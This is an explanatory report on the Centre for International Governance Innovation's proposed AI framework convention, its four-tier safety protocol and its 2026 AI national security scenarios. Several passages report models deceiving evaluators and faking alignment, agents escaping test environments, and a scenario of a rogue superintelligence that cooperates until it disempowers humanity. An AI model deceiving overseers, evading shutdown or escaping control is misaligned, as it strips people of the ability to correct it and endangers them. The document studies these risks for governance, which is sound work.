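# The Centre for International Governance Innovation's work on global AI governance and risk

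## The organisation and its case for global rules on AI

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a Canadian think tank that studies problems countries have to manage together. One of its programmes, the Global AI Risks Initiative, argues that states need binding agreements to manage the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its staff proposed such a treaty in 2024. A set of security scenarios followed in 2026, after a workshop with the Canadian government.

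Jim Balsillie, then co-head of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, founded CIGI in Waterloo, Ontario, in 2001. In February 2003, Research Money reported, Balsillie and his co-head, Mike Lazaridis, gave it company shares worth $30 million. The gift triggered a matching federal grant and left CIGI with an endowment that would yield about $3.5 million a year. CIGI's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) lists only the governments of Canada and Ontario and Balsillie as supporters. CIGI also receives project money, including a National Defence grant for 2025–26 recorded in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register. The Initiative therefore tries to persuade a federal government that helps fund CIGI. The Initiative is one of more than a dozen programmes at CIGI, and much of the centre's AI work does not concern catastrophic risk. Its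 *Publications* page and programme list include work on military AI, China's influence on technical standards, the African philosophy of ubuntu as a guide to AI governance, and the use of AI in refugee protection. CIGI's *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), which calls for private donors to set up a provisional global body, is closer to the Initiative's concerns.

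### The Global AI Risks Initiative

The Initiative aims to advance the international governance that global AI risks will require, partly by giving governments practical policy options. It took shape between 2022, when its executive director, Duncan Cass-Beggs, left the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 2024, when it published its treaty proposal. Cass-Beggs had led strategic foresight at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, for six years, and had earlier directed foresight at Policy Horizons Canada, a federal government body, according to the OECD profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. The Initiative's work reflects that background. People who do foresight for governments lay out several possible futures, including some that look far-fetched, and ask what a government would need to have ready for each, rather than trying to identify the most likely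 one.

The team is small. The director, two senior research associates and a programme manager wrote *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which set out the treaty. The 2026 scenarios had two authors, one of whom, Matthew da Mota, had left CIGI in October 2025. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $300,000 for the Initiative under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. That is a large sum for a group this size, and the funder already shared the group's central worry.

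CIGI published both the treaty proposal and the scenarios with a notice that the opinions are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect the views of CIGI or its board. The 2024 authors also call their recommendations preliminary. But CIGI was not far removed from their paper, as they thank its president, Paul Samson, for "substantive contributions" to it.

### AGI, ASI, loss of control and middle powers

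Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds people at most or all of them. Neither definition is exact. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe AGI as a kind of virtual worker that can do, at expert level, anything a person can do at a computer. They concede that "vastly exceeding" human ability is a vague standard for ASI, and suggest that the gap between an ASI and an adult human might be as wide as the gap between that adult and an insect. They also expect AGI to be a brief stage, because whoever builds one could run many copies around the clock, faster than any human team, and the copies could work on better AI.

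The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning in Washington. An executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" already covered. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that a word for all AI can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. CIGI's authors use "superintelligence" in the older sense, for a threshold that AI has not yet crossed.

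Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In the dramatic version, a system deceives its operators, gathers resources and evades attempts to switch it off. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe a slow version, in which every system does what its user wants, but competition pushes firms and governments to hand over one decision after another to AI until people no longer matter much as workers or decision makers. A safety test on any single system would not detect this.

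A middle power is a state with diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer of its own. Canada is the usual example, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) calls it one. Most of the risks to such a state come from AI systems that foreign companies build under foreign laws, which partly explains why a Canadian think tank would take up the subject.

### How a framework convention works

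Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose a framework convention, a treaty that fixes shared aims, principles and procedures first and leaves specific duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a separate agreement under the convention covering one issue, which states negotiate and decide whether to join separately from the others. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, call this a two-step process, in which the obligations start out underspecified and protocols fill them in.

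The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 is the best-known case. Its parties agreed on the goal of holding greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below the level at which they would dangerously disturb the climate, and created a regular meeting, the Conference of the Parties, to carry the work forward. Binding caps on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries took on individual targets for 2008 to 2012. Kyoto did not enter into force until 2005. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, which is also under the convention though not called a protocol, the parties instead let each country set its own target.

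That history shows why framework conventions appeal to treaty designers and why they worry people who want binding rules quickly. Nearly every state joined the climate convention, because joining required little of them and the contentious questions could wait. But a state that has joined a framework convention has no obligations under a protocol it doesn't join, and the climate convention's first binding targets took legal effect almost thirteen years after it was adopted. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think AI could pose global-scale dangers within a few years. They therefore want the convention and its first protocol, on safety, as soon as possible, with a core group of states going first if necessary. Villalobos and Maas (2024) would address the delay differently, by writing specific obligations into the convention itself on issues where states already converge. They regard this hybrid as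 imperfect but possibly the most tractable option for AI. Their judgement is not wholly independent of CIGI's, since Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare, the treaty proposal's two lead authors, commented on the chapter.

### Sharing the gains

Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their case for a treaty on three global challenges, the first of which is sharing the benefits of AI. They argue that markets would distribute these benefits badly. Many people could not use AI tools because they are not online. In the 2023 figures they cite, 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with as many as 91 percent in Europe. Companies would also invest too little in vaccines, green technology and teaching materials, because most of the value goes to people who never pay for it. Everyone would gain something from cheaper goods, but whoever controls the most productive systems could keep a large share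 of the gains.

Ordinary aid and subsidies could help with access and public goods without a new treaty. Distributing the surplus is harder because a government cannot tax profits that arise under another government's jurisdiction. A poor country with no AI industry therefore has no claim on the surplus unless richer states have agreed to one.

The authors argue that states and companies are more likely to promise to share the gains from AI before those gains exist. Nobody yet knows for certain who the winners will be, and pledging part of a fortune that may never arrive costs almost nothing today. Their example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away any profits above a very large sum, such as one percent of the world's economic output. The authors also argue that early promises are more likely to be honoured, which seems to me the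 weaker claim.

The company or country that gains the fortune will have a strong incentive to reinterpret the pledge, and by then it may be powerful enough to do so. An early promise would need a means of enforcement that still works once the winner has that power.

### Dangers that cross borders

The case rests mainly on risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues focus on two dangers that could be both global and extreme. One is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group could use AI to design a new pathogen, or an attacker could use it to disable critical infrastructure in many countries at once. The other is loss of control over AI. In both cases the harm can start in one country and reach all the others, because pandemics and software that copies itself can spread even to states with careful AI laws. A government could therefore regulate every laboratory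 on its own soil perfectly and still leave its citizens exposed to careless developers elsewhere.

Competition makes this worse. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that companies and governments may knowingly build and adopt systems they cannot reliably control if they fear a rival will do so first. Each would prefer that everyone slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone. This is the standard reason for a binding agreement rather than separate national policies, and it holds even if every government is well informed and means well.

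Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. They do not claim that disaster is likely. Their argument is strong as a case for preparing but much less complete as a case for any particular treaty, because a treaty also has drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or power handed to a new international body, and the small probability has to be weighed against them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept this in principle, and want restrictions to be proportionate to the risk, with benefits also weighed.

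### Who decides

Cass-Beggs and colleagues observe that a small, unrepresentative group of people in rich countries currently decides which AI systems to build and release. In effect, this group is also deciding whether humanity should create systems far more capable than itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that nobody has authorised this group to make such choices for the world, and that everyone affected should have some representation in the process.

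This complaint would apply even if AI turned out to be safe and its benefits spread widely, since a good result does not give the people who chose it a right to choose for others. For middle powers, the complaint is also practical. Companies often keep their most capable models unreleased, as Bello points out, so Canada and the European Union may be unable to see the systems they would want a say over. But it is hard to name a better decision maker. Many states do not represent their own citizens, and a council of governments could be slow, deadlocked or dominated by its largest members. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call for a process that is effective, just and representative, but those aims can conflict, and committing to all of them in general terms does not settle which should take priority.

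### What the case assumes

The case for global rules combines claims about AI's future capabilities with claims about how states will behave, and a reader can accept either set and reject the other.

CIGI's work on AI assumes that AGI or ASI may arrive soon, that advanced systems could help a small group to kill on a huge scale or could escape human control, and that reliable methods of control may not be ready in time. In 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues saw a possibility, "albeit small", that AI could pose global-scale risks within a few years. By 2026 Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought AGI and ASI might be only one or two years away. They also cited experiments in which existing models deceived their evaluators or pretended to share their developers' aims. Since then AI agents have escaped from their test environments, and those incidents have intensified the debate over risk, according to *How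 can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

Some parts of the case do not depend on the most dramatic of these assumptions. A system can be weaponized if it gives real help to someone with bad intentions, even if it is not superintelligent. The objection to a few companies deciding for everyone applies to choices they are making now. The proposal to forbid some systems outright depends most on the claims about ASI and control.

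The political assumptions are that national laws and markets cannot manage AI's risks, that rival powers will accept limits on a technology each wants to lead, that they can check one another's compliance, and that all this can happen before the dangerous systems exist. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that states will have strong incentives to break their commitments. They base their hope mainly on a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, and note that both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a statement on AI's risks and the need for international collaboration. The declaration was not binding. By September 2026 the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action, and Karadeglija (2026), in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, reported that Trump vehemently opposed it.

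The later sections mainly test these political assumptions against the design of the treaty, Canada's response and the UN's record. They test the assumptions about AI less, because the 2026 scenarios assume different levels of capability and control and describe what would follow from each.

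## The proposed treaty and its safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention itself to be easy to sign. Its suggested objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive artificial intelligence on behalf of all humanity", and its aims match the three challenges of sharing benefits, reducing risks and making legitimate decisions. Its principles are cooperation, inclusivity, equity, proportionality, effectiveness, preparedness and adaptability, and few governments would object to any of them in the abstract.

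Under the proposed treaty, states would agree to prepare for worst cases, so a signatory could not easily argue that a disaster was too unlikely to plan for. They would also agree that joint action must be fully effective while intruding as little as possible on sovereignty. Those two demands will often conflict, and a state that disliked a rule could always appeal to sovereignty.

The convention would create a Conference of the Parties like the climate convention's, along with the usual procedures for reviewing progress and resolving disputes. To speed up agreement, the authors suggest leaving all other institutions to the protocols. They sketch nine possible protocols:

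| Challenge | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Sharing the benefits | Access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods; sharing of the gains in productivity |
| Reducing the risks | Public safety; concentration of power over AI; AI "super-persuasion" and freedom of thought; military use |
| Deciding legitimately | Decisions on AI developments that affect all humanity; global reflection on AGI and sentient AI |

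The list is only an illustration. The authors accept that existing agreements may already cover some of these topics, and that others might suit a separate treaty better.

### Why safety comes first

The Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI (the Safety Protocol) is the only protocol with a design. The authors give three reasons for negotiating it early. First, weaponized or uncontrolled AI could cause trillions of dollars in damage and millions or even billions of deaths. Second, harm on this scale could become possible within a few years or less. Third, every society has an interest in avoiding mass death, so agreement may be easier to reach than on, say, redistributing income.

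The argument from severity is the strongest, because a catastrophe would also destroy the chance to share AI's benefits or deliberate about its future. The argument from shared interest is weaker, because governments can want to avoid a catastrophe and still disagree about how likely it is and whose companies should accept limits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not want the other topics to wait, and note that governments can negotiate several agreements at once.

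### What states would have to do

The Safety Protocol would place three main duties on states. A state could not allow anyone within its "sphere of effective control" to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety. It would have to enforce common standards, such as limits on risk, rules for companies that supply computing power, liability law and the accreditation of outside safety evaluators. It would also have to cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on its territory.

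On its face, the phrase about effective control would cover a government's own military laboratories as well as private companies. The prohibition has an odd exception for systems that "the international community" has authorized. This exception would allow risks that the authors call unacceptable in the same sentence, and they do not explain when anyone would use it. The loose wording is forgivable because they offer all three duties as possibilities for negotiators to consider.

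### The four risk tiers

How strict the rules are for a given AI system would depend on its risk, which the authors define as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. They propose four tiers:

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | None, though governments may regulate as they wish |
| Two | Manageable | Development and use require a licence that meets common standards |
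| Three | Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better controls reduce the risk |

National authorities could issue the licences in tier two. An applicant might have to pass an outside safety evaluation and show that it could protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from determined hackers. The joint laboratory in tier three is a response to competition, since a single international laboratory would have no rivals. The labels are slightly confusing because "tolerable" systems, which are tolerable only inside the laboratory, are more dangerous than "manageable" ones.

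The main attraction of the tiers is that they separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the scientific question of how much risk a system poses. The treaty could also adapt without renegotiation. If researchers found a reliable way to control a type of system, that type could move from tier four to tier three, and perhaps later to tier two.

However, a regulator would often have to choose a tier before the model has been trained and can be tested, so the regulator would need a proxy for its abilities. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Training compute has become a less reliable guide, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a scientific review that governments agreed to support at the Bletchley summit. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing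 power when it runs. A company could therefore train a model under a tier two licence and end up with a tier three system.

### Who estimates, decides and enforces

Five institutions would run this scheme, and some could be adapted from existing bodies. A scientific Commission would estimate the risk of different types of AI system and update its estimates as evidence came in. A political Council would decide how much risk is acceptable by setting the limits between tiers. The Council would also choose the priorities of the joint Laboratory, which would do safety research and be the only facility allowed to train systems above the licensing limit. The Laboratory could train such systems only where the global benefits justified the risk and the Council authorized it on the Agency's recommendation.

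The Agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that apply them and monitor both states and companies. In a country without an accredited body, the Agency could issue licences and carry out audits itself. An Adjudicator would settle disputes between states and hear cases from places where the law is inadequate, such as those with no rules on liability for AI.

Enforcement would involve nearly all of the treaty's bodies. The Agency would detect a violation and recommend a response, the Adjudicator could propose penalties, and the Council would decide on sanctions. None of these bodies would have its own means of coercion, so enforcement would ultimately depend on the member states. If the Council deadlocked, even a violation that everyone acknowledged might have no consequences.

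The Council's other possible powers include amending the Safety Protocol and adopting new legal frameworks, which the Adjudicator would then apply. A state that joined would be accepting rules that the Council could later change, and the authors do not say who would sit on the Council or how it would vote.

The Laboratory makes this more serious because the Safety Protocol would put the most capable AI that anyone may lawfully build in that single facility, and whoever controlled the Council would control the facility. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list concentration of power as a subject for its own protocol, but the Safety Protocol is the one they want early. They insist that a legitimate and globally representative process should make all decisions about global risks, but the treaty would need to back that principle with safeguards against capture before the Laboratory trained anything.

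### Slow progress and fast progress

The paper tests the design against two opposite futures. In the first, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers find good methods of control. Governments could then regulate most systems themselves, and international rules would cover basics such as cybersecurity and the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The Laboratory would have little to do, and no system would be in tier four.

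In the other scenario, AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it reliably. The licensing system would then have to stop members from building dangerous models and keep outsiders from obtaining the computing power to build them. Many of the most advanced systems could exist only in the Laboratory, and even the Laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could.

The authors expect reality to fall between these futures, and think a breakthrough in safety or a drop in the price of computing could shift it suddenly. They argue that the same institutions could cope with either future. But in both scenarios it is clear whether the methods of control work. The design would face a harder test if AI advanced quickly and the available safeguards helped somewhat, but nobody could tell how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a situation closer to this, with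 rapid gains in capability, safeguards that have improved but still fail, and little evidence of how well they work in real use.

### A worked example

Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no numerical limits, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose tier two ends at a 1 in 100,000 chance of global catastrophe per year, and tier three ends at 1 in 10,000. A company wants to build a new model, and the Commission's experts' estimates of its risk range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 20,000.

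Under the proposal, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range when scientists are uncertain. Here that estimate is 1 in 20,000, which is too risky for tier two but within the limit for tier three, so only the Laboratory could build the model. If regulators used the lowest estimate instead, the company could build it under a licence.

Averaging the estimates would not avoid the problem, because the tier would depend on the type of average. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is about 1 in 39,000, which would put the model in tier three. The geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1 in 141,000, which would put it in tier two. Always following the most cautious estimate at least avoids an argument about averages. It also gives the company a reason to pay for better evidence, since it could get its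 licence if new tests ruled out the higher estimates.

The rule also gives great influence to the most pessimistic expert. A single additional estimate of 1 in 5,000 would put the model in tier four and prohibit it everywhere, if the Commission considered the estimate reasonable. A model's classification could therefore depend on who decides which estimates are reasonable, and the proposal includes no procedure for this.

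The authors' benchmark is nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. That happens to equal the invented ceiling for tier three, but the events are hardly comparable. Core damage ruins a reactor and may or may not hurt people outside the plant. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 100 deaths a year if it would kill a million people, and 100,000 if it would kill a billion. By the authors' definition of risk, the limit for a global catastrophe should be much lower than the limit for core damage. Other industries already use lower limits for lesser disasters. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in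 a billion flight hours.

The tiers apply to one system at a time, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no limit on the total risk from all systems. Fifty licensed models, each just below the invented limit for tier two, would together pose a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year if their risks were independent, which is five times the maximum for a single model in tier three. This gap is common in the field. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers rarely explain how they combine separate risks, even within one model.

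### Can anyone measure the risk yet?

The most obvious objection to the tiers is that nobody can measure AI risk well enough to use them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues conceded in 2024 that methods for measuring it were in their infancy. They recommended precaution for now and thought reliable methods might be developed in the coming years.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such methods are not yet available. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability is only a proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often other defences would stop them. Companies also do not usually state in numbers how much risk they are willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*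 (2025) gave one developer a score of zero percent on this criterion. The developer had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probabilities.

Researchers have made some progress towards real estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a danger into scenarios and estimate how often someone starts each chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to the end, and how much harm results. They applied the method to cyberattacks that use AI, starting with the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much an AI system's test scores should raise each number, and a simulation turns their answers into a range of expected damage per year.

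Cyberattacks are a relatively easy case because they happen often and leave records, but the results still depend heavily on assumptions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and note that most models treat the steps of an attack as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. To use invented numbers again, if an attack has two steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, it succeeds 1 percent of the time when the steps are independent and 10 percent of the time when they always succeed or fail together. That tenfold error is as wide as all of tier three in the example above.

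There is also no good way to check the answers. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter here have never happened. These doubts come partly from people who build such models, including Malcolm Murray, who was lead author of the cyberattack method and co-wrote the workshop report.

One finding by Jackson and colleagues is a particular problem for the Safety Protocol. Setting a safety threshold requires something near an upper bound on risk, but the workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds, because a risk model covers only the scenarios that someone has thought to include. The precautionary rule protects against disagreement among experts, but if all of them have missed the same scenario, even the most cautious estimate will be too low. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing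 that for frontier AI nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. If so, more data about known scenarios would be of limited help.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues ask for an "adequate margin of error", which is the natural remedy, but it is hard to know what margin is adequate when an estimate leaves out an unknown amount.

As of late 2026, nobody could reliably tell a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. This is a serious problem for setting numerical limits between tiers, but a smaller one for using tiers at all. Jackson and colleagues note that risk models with different estimates of the absolute risk may still show that the same safeguards would reduce it most. Precaution can also work without exact probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers strengthened the safeguards on new AI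 models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. States could begin with similarly rough tiers. They would probably argue harder over these tiers than companies do over their own rules, because placing a system in tier three would mean taking a product away from its developer and giving the work to an international laboratory.

Another response is to depend less on prediction. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé recommend making societies more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. These measures are useful however likely the harm is. But a government cannot use them to decide whether to let a company train a particular model, and they offer little protection against a disaster from which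 nobody recovers.

### What the proposal leaves blank

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists this one among several that call for concrete measures, while many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The proposal is specific about institutions but much less so about the terms on which states would join them.

The authors acknowledge some of the gaps. They do not know how much assurance of safety to require, who should measure it, or whether such assurance is possible for an unprecedented technology. They also leave open how to persuade states to accept limits and how to verify compliance.

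The proposal has other gaps that it does not mention. It sets no numerical limits for the tiers and does not define how large a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. It also lacks voting rules for the Council, a list of penalties, and a budget, although the Laboratory would be expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. The Laboratory would need at least as much, because it is meant to work beyond the limits of licensed companies.

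The proposal does not specify how many states, or which ones, must ratify the Safety Protocol before it takes effect. If the core group that ratified first did not include the countries with the leading AI companies, the tiers would at first apply mainly to states with no tier three systems to give up.

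## The 2025 security scenarios and CIGI's influence in Canada

On March 26, 2025, the Initiative and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The organisers had sent participants a background paper describing several ways AI might develop by 2030, and groups discussed what each would mean for national security. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026.

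The scenarios come from the background paper and are its authors' work, not the participants'. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect their views or those of their employers. An appendix summarises the participants' remarks under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell whether an alarming remark came from an intelligence officer or an AI researcher.

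### Choosing five futures out of thirty

The authors combined three uncertainties. AI capabilities could stall, reach a plateau, keep growing fast, accelerate to AGI by 2030, or grow exponentially to ASI. People could have high or low control over the systems. There could be many leading developers, a few close rivals, or one with an unassailable lead. Together, these possibilities make 30 combinations.

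They reduced these to five mainly by favouring extreme cases, which are harder to handle and which governments tend to neglect. They treated the plateau and fast growth as nearly the same, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last, and they skipped AGI because they expect it to lead to ASI almost at once. Two of the five scenarios involve ASI that people can control. They think this highly unlikely, but kept it because some companies and policy makers are counting on it.

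Scenarios chosen this way can help officials find gaps in preparation, but they don't measure how likely any outcome is. Three of the five feature ASI by 2030, which does not mean that ASI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by then. Officials can look for gaps by asking which department would take charge in each scenario and what legal powers it would have.

The selection also leaves out a scenario in which AI is powerful, though still short of AGI, and people control it badly. In both scenarios without ASI, people control AI fairly well. The authors reason that less capable systems are easier to control, and that reliable systems spread further and so cause more problems of misuse and dependence. The missing scenario looks worth studying after AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026.

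### The five scenarios

*AI Stall* is the mildest scenario. AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, and nobody expects AGI before 2050. The economy still changes a great deal as businesses learn to use the AI they have. The main danger is misuse, because cheap and reliable systems help criminals and terrorists with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The authors would encourage adoption, support workers who lose their jobs and strengthen defences. They call the lack of progress "highly unrealistic" and use the scenario to mark the lower end of the range.

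In *Precarious Precipice*, AI outperforms people at many tasks and AGI may be one breakthrough away. A country that adopts too little AI falls behind its rivals, while one that adopts too much risks a gradual loss of control, and competition makes it hard for any one country to hold a middle course. The authors suggest joint limits on automation in critical areas, and monitoring of AI research so that governments could pause a jump to AGI. They come closest to describing a future they would like when they note that governments could deliberately create a plateau by banning AGI and ASI. If the ban held, they think, the world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious.

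*Hypercompetition* describes a world with several controllable ASIs. In one version, they belong to five companies, two American, two Chinese and one from another country, each controlled by its chief executive and a few colleagues. In the other, the American and Chinese governments have one each. The main danger is a catastrophic war that starts through fear or miscalculation. The proposed responses include arms control, limits on AI in military decisions, and protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", meant to make an attack on a rival's AI project less likely to escalate.

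*Hyperpower* describes a single controllable ASI, which its owner could use to rule everyone else permanently. The authors doubt that a democracy's checks and balances would hold if the faction with the ASI also commanded the army. They suggest putting the system under an international organisation that includes rival military powers, each of which could retaliate if another tried to seize it. They argue that even citizens of established democracies might be safer under this arrangement.

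In *Rogue ASI*, nobody controls the system. It cooperates until it no longer needs people, and then disempowers or destroys them. The authors' priority is to prevent this through a binding agreement, at least among the leading AI powers, because they think it would probably be too late to stop such a system once it could outthink humanity. Governments could also plan, as a last resort, to destroy the data centre where the system emerged or shut down the internet, with enough analogue backups for society to keep functioning.

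### Precarious Precipice has partly arrived

*Precarious Precipice* assumes that by 2030 AI agents can complete tasks that take a human expert several hours or days, in fields such as coding and engineering. The research organisation METR uses a similar measure, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, reached about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the assumption came true for software about four years early.

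At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of only 27 minutes. Low reliability matters less to a programmer, who can discard a bad attempt and run the agent again, than to the operator of a power grid, who may not get a second try. The scenario also includes millions of humanoid robots and much more reliable AI across the economy, and a test of task length cannot show whether those are close. Still, governments should probably treat *Precarious Precipice* more as a description of problems they are starting to have than as a forecast for 2030.

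### What the participants said

Participants wanted a system for reporting AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and international monitoring of AI capabilities with agreed responses when a system crosses a threshold. Some members of the group discussing rogue ASI considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy the world's electronics, but they acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

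The groups reacted very differently to an American and a Chinese monopoly on ASI. The group that considered a Chinese monopoly identified no benefits, and some of its members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several regarded the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should hope to be on good terms with the United States. The group that considered an American monopoly was also worried, and several of its members saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk. These reactions suggest how difficult it would be, even among sympathetic participants, to build support for the joint control by rival powers that the authors favour.

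One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands, and the authors list distributed control among the main lessons of the day. This is a problem for the 2024 treaty, with its single joint laboratory. Rival powers could partly address the concern by sharing control of the laboratory, but the laboratory would remain a tempting target.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their policy suggestions into "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the first and only prepare the second, but they think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, and describe the costs as relatively modest. That is plausible for incident reporting but much less so for the bets, some of which conflict. The bet for *AI Stall* is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles,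 while *Precarious Precipice* may call for international limits on adoption, so a government could prepare for both but not fully carry out both at once.

### The advice to prevent AGI and ASI

The most far-reaching recommendation is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include this among the recommendations that participants raised, but the appendix only partly supports this. The group on rogue ASI wanted international agreements to avoid that outcome and concluded that nothing justified risking humanity's future on uncontrolled ASI, but the appendix does not list a ban on AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also propose something milder in their own table of policy options, which is that governments develop the ability to prevent ASI "if necessary". A government could accept that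 proposal without supporting a ban now.

The advice mostly applies the fourth tier of the 2024 treaty, though it may seem to go further because that tier forbids systems based on their estimated risk and names no particular technology. The test is still whether the risk is tolerable. Since there is no proven method of controlling AGI, the precautionary rule that Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed might well put AGI in the fourth tier even without this advice.

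The 2024 design would prohibit a system once regulators had judged its risk unacceptable, whereas the 2026 advice would prohibit AGI and ASI until someone showed that they were safe enough. The 2026 prohibition therefore depends heavily on the definition of AGI, but the advice says only that it should be "appropriately defined". A company could build a system that matched experts at almost everything and argue that its remaining weaknesses meant it was not AGI. The advice calls for scientists to set capability thresholds for this reason, but a threshold low enough to cover such a system might also cover useful ones. The advice does not specify who could build AGI after approval. Under the 2024 tiers, only the joint laboratory could build it if the risk was found tolerable.

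### A coalition of middle powers

A worldwide ban would need the cooperation of the governments that host the leading AI companies. If those governments are unwilling, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want others to lay the groundwork for agreements that the AI powers could join later. They expect that what is politically possible could change suddenly, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments that then wanted a treaty could build on this earlier work.

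Cass-Beggs took this further in a 2026 talk in Toronto, arguing that a coalition of willing middle powers should lead urgent work on global AI risks. According to the summary on Trajectory Labs' event page, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, Canada has no direct influence over the leading AI companies, but it could help lead an international effort while continuing to adopt AI and develop its own.

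The organisers left the question of Canada's leverage, the hardest part of the case, to a discussion with the audience. At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, because Canada lacks the chips to make such a demand alone. But a coalition of countries without leading AI companies would gain leverage only by offering or withholding something that those companies or their governments want, such as access to a large market. Another speaker reported that some employees of the leading American companies wanted middle powers to step in. Their support may help with information and public pressure, but it does not give anyone the power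 to stop a training run.

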